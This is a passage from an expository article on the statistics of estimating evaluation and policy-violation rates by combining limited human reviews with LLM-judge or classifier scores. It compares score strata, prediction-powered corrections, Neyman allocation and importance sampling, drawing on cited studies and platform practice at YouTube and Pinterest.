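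| 50% | 0.74 | 101 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 151 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 242 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 359 |

Using the judge cuts the number of human reviews by nearly three quarters in the first row but only 7% in the last. Evaluators have to estimate ρ² in advance, usually from a pilot. If the estimate is too high, they will collect too few reviews, so Kim suggests planning with a low value. The method also treats the human ratings as correct.

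Kim also considers different review rates for different categories. People should review a larger share of the items in categories where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In an example with two categories of 500 items each, ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 reviews takes 33 reviews in the first category and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. A single rate for both categories would take about 101 reviews by the same formula.

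Kim reports a saving of at most 12.9% from reviewing the two categories at different rates, when ρ² is 0.8 in one category and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%. Differences in the judge's quality between categories are therefore a fairly weak reason to abandon equal quotas. Differences in category size matter much more for estimating the whole-dataset rate, where MemeSafetyBench's equal split has a design effect of about 5.

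### Strata, corrections or both?

Survey statisticians have long used corrections like this one. In AI evaluation, they are known as prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the correction with stratified sampling, using a separate coefficient for each stratum. A single coefficient can be too strong for some answers and too weak for others, because a judge may be good at confirming correct answers but bad at spotting wrong ones.

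Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries, question answering and photographs of galaxies, with ten strata based on the automatic scores. On the summaries, about 300 human ratings combined with automatic scores gave as narrow a confidence interval as 600 human ratings alone. The guarantee behind these intervals holds only for large samples. The experiments didn't compare the method with a plain average of human ratings from the same score strata, so they don't show how much the correction contributed.

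*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026) makes that comparison. The researchers took four datasets with complete human labels, hid the labels, and revealed only those that each method selected. AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017) record which of two responses people preferred. Two language models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, scored these pairs. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an existing automatic system supplied the scores.

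In the main tests, each method could use human labels for a quarter of the items. The baseline method divided the items into ten strata by score, or ten within each existing group, such as a task type. It sampled from each stratum in proportion to its size and took a weighted average of the human labels, with no correction.

Most of the improvement came from the score strata. Without them, squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. Shuffling the scores removed the benefit, so it came from the information in the scores. The table shows the change in squared error from this baseline after further steps.

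| Further step | Preference datasets | 19 question-answering systems |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible fixed correction | 1.0% to 3.5% lower | 1.5% to 5.3% lower |
| Practical correction, fitted to the sample | 0.1% to 0.5% higher | 2.5% lower to 0.4% higher |
| Unequal quotas based on the scores | 7.1% lower to 3.9% higher | 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher |

The first row gives the full range of gains, 1.00% to 5.27%. Even these small gains require coefficients that evaluators could calculate only if they already had every human label. Fitting a separate coefficient in each of the ten strata raised the error on the preference datasets by 3% to 9%.

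Without score strata, corrections cut squared error on the preference datasets by about 5% to 38%. They add little to narrow score strata because responses in the same stratum already have nearly the same score. A correction is therefore most useful when the sample already exists or the strata are broad.

### When unequal quotas help or hurt

The last row of the table comes from a version of Neyman allocation that uses the judge's scores to estimate the spread of human labels in each stratum. If the judge rates answers in a stratum as 99% likely to be supported on average, the estimated spread is small, so the method assigns few reviews there.

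This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. For the system with the largest gain, people had given the same label to every answer in each of the five lowest-scoring strata. Reviews there were nearly useless, so moving them to other strata made the estimate more precise.

For the system with the largest loss, the judge's scores in the top stratum were close to 1, but people considered only 77% of those answers supported. Because of these overconfident scores, the method cut that stratum's quota from 25 reviews to five, which makes its part of the variance more than six times as large. Error rose in 26 of 27 tests when the researchers made the scores more extreme, and fell in 20 when they made them less extreme.

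*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports a clearer benefit from unequal quotas. With five strata based on an automatic signal, equal and proportional quotas each cut squared error by about 9% compared with random sampling, while quotas based on each stratum's estimated spread cut it by about 16%.

A pilot can show where the judge is overconfident, but it uses up reviews. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, pilots took about a fifth of the labels. Quotas learned from the pilot alone did worse than score-based quotas for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better than score-based quotas for 17 of them, with a median reduction in squared error of about 7%. On the preference datasets, averaging helped in only one of eight tests.

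But the 95% intervals were too narrow. The table shows how often they contained the true rate when the researchers pooled the pilot labels with the later ones.

| How the final quotas were set | Share of intervals containing the true rate |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 93.8% to 95.1% |
| Average of learned and score-based quotas | 88.1% to 93.5% |
| Learned from the pilot | 75.2% to 91.2% |

One cause was that pooling pilot labels with later ones biased the estimate by up to 1.8 percentage points. The other was that the estimated variance was unstable, because it came from few labels per stratum. To test the second cause, the researchers combined the labels in an unbiased way. The variance estimates were then right on average, but only because a few very large ones offset many that were too small. In 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the system, the estimated variance was less than half the true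 variance. Intervals based on the estimated variances contained the true rate only 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 94% to 95% for intervals based on the correct variance.

More precise rates don't necessarily make it easier to pick the best system. With 100 labels per system, score-based quotas led to the wrong winner in 14.2% of runs, compared with 10.1% for proportional quotas. The researchers recommend starting with a proportional sample from five to ten score strata and taking a weighted average of the human labels. Fewer strata may be better when there are fewer reviews.

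### Estimating a rate from the judge's error rates

Evaluators can also let the judge label everything and use human labels only to measure its errors. Choi and colleagues studied this approach with language models that judged other models' answers to test questions. If *q* is the share of answers the judge accepts, *s* the share of correct answers it accepts (its sensitivity), and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts (its false-positive rate), then

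estimated accuracy = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a judge accepts 70% of all answers, 95% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.70 − 0.35)/(0.95 − 0.35), or about 58%. The division also magnifies any error in the three measured rates. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Dividing by the difference, 0.44, more than doubles the errors.

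Choi and colleagues compared this approach with having people check a random sample of answers directly. Each of eight models judged the other seven, which made 56 pairs. On the text questions of MMLU-Pro, only 6 pairs would have needed fewer human labels than direct review, and on MMMU-Pro, none would have. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, would have saved about 31% of the labels. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct review.

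These figures are optimistic because they assume unlimited automatic judgments and ignore the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to test the judge on. The judge also costs money to run, so for the six favourable pairs, the approach saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. At the 8.3 cents per label in the study of TikTok comments, none of the six would have saved money, though expert safety labels cost far more.

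This result seems to conflict with Kim's formula, in which any judge with some predictive value reduces the number of human reviews needed. The results differ because the two methods use the human labels differently. Kim's method estimates the rate from the labels and uses the judge to adjust that estimate, while the method Choi and colleagues tested uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors.

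Suppose 90% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones. By Kim's formula, using this judge would require about a third fewer human labels than direct review if it judged a very large number of answers. By the formula from Choi and colleagues, it would require over 80% more. The 6 out of 56 result is therefore evidence against relying on the judge's error rates, but not against score strata or corrections.

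### Rare policy violations

Online platforms faced the same problem before LLM judges existed. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube estimated the share of videos that broke its rules. Estimating a rare rate to within 20% of its value takes roughly 100 confirmed violations. If one video in 1,000 breaks a rule, finding that many takes about 100,000 random reviews.

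YouTube used importance sampling, in which a video's chance of selection depends on a classifier's score. If all videos count equally, the best chance is proportional to the square root of the violation rate expected at that score, so a video with an expected rate of 16% is four times as likely to be selected as one with 1%. Sampling weights then correct for these unequal chances.

This, combined with weighting by score stratum, more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the interval over 30% narrower. A random sample would need about twice as many reviews to narrow the interval as much.

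Reviewers see few low-score videos and may find no violations among them, which makes the interval too narrow. In one of Liu's simulations, the estimated standard error was then 40% too small on average. People who upload bad videos may also learn to avoid high scores. Liu suggests drawing part of the sample, usually 10% to 50%, without regard to the scores. At 10%, no video can get more than ten times its normal weight.

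*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which estimates the daily share of views that go to violating content. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its risk score. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. The number of reviews needed doesn't fall by the same factor, because unequal weights make the estimate less precise.

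At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled items, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy area. People label a random part of the sample and a separate test set to check the model. Checking matters most when violations are rare. If 0.5% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless views, the measured rate is 0.95%, nearly double the true one. A larger sample wouldn't fix this error, but the formula based on the model's error rates could. Dobi and colleagues prefer to leave the main figure uncorrected and monitor the error rates. They keep the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

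Importance sampling can also apply to a single prompt that rarely produces a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes generating answers with a substitute model and reweighting them to estimate how often the original model would answer harmfully.

### Score strata inside harm categories

Each harm category can keep an equal quota of reviews, which is then divided among score strata within the category. Each combination of category and score stratum then has its own sampling weight. Huang and colleagues nested their strata in this way, first by model and then by the judge's output. They merged one output that the judge rarely gave with the adjacent one.

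MemeSafetyBench's quota of 13 reviews per task is too small for five or ten score strata, but it is enough for two, based on the judge's yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the judge marks 15% of a large task's responses as completed and agrees with humans on 93% of all responses, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. A proportional split gives 2 reviews to responses marked completed and 11 to the rest. Stratifying this way reduces the margin of error on the completion rate from about 19 percentage points to 13, by the normal approximation, which is rough for so few reviews.

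The same strata reduce the variance of the agreement rate by only 7%, because the judge's verdict is a weak predictor of whether the judge was right. The strata would hardly have helped for Lee and colleagues' own purpose.

Even with score strata, an equal split can still estimate the whole-dataset rate less precisely than a simple random sample of the same size. If every task had the same rates as in this example, 390 equally split reviews would estimate the overall completion rate to within about 8 points without the verdict strata and 5.5 points with them. A simple random sample of 390 would estimate it to within 3.5 points without using scores.

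Lee and colleagues could also correct the completion rate for Qwen-2.5-VL-32B without any new reviews. For each task, they would take the judge's completion rate over all responses, add the average difference between the human and judge labels in the 13 reviews, and then weight the tasks by size. With 7% disagreement, the margin would be about 6 points. Fixing *b* at 1 would be best, because 13 labels are too few to estimate a coefficient for each task.

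With 100 reviews per category, five to ten score strata become practical, with 10 to 20 reviews in each if the strata are equal in size. Evaluators could also move reviews from categories where the judge does well to those where it does badly. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested a similar idea by collecting more human ratings from groups of annotators whose ratings a language model predicted poorly. For politeness ratings, the average error for people aged 50 and over fell from 13.6 percentage points under uniform sampling to 11.2. But the average error across all three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points, because the other groups contributed fewer ratings.
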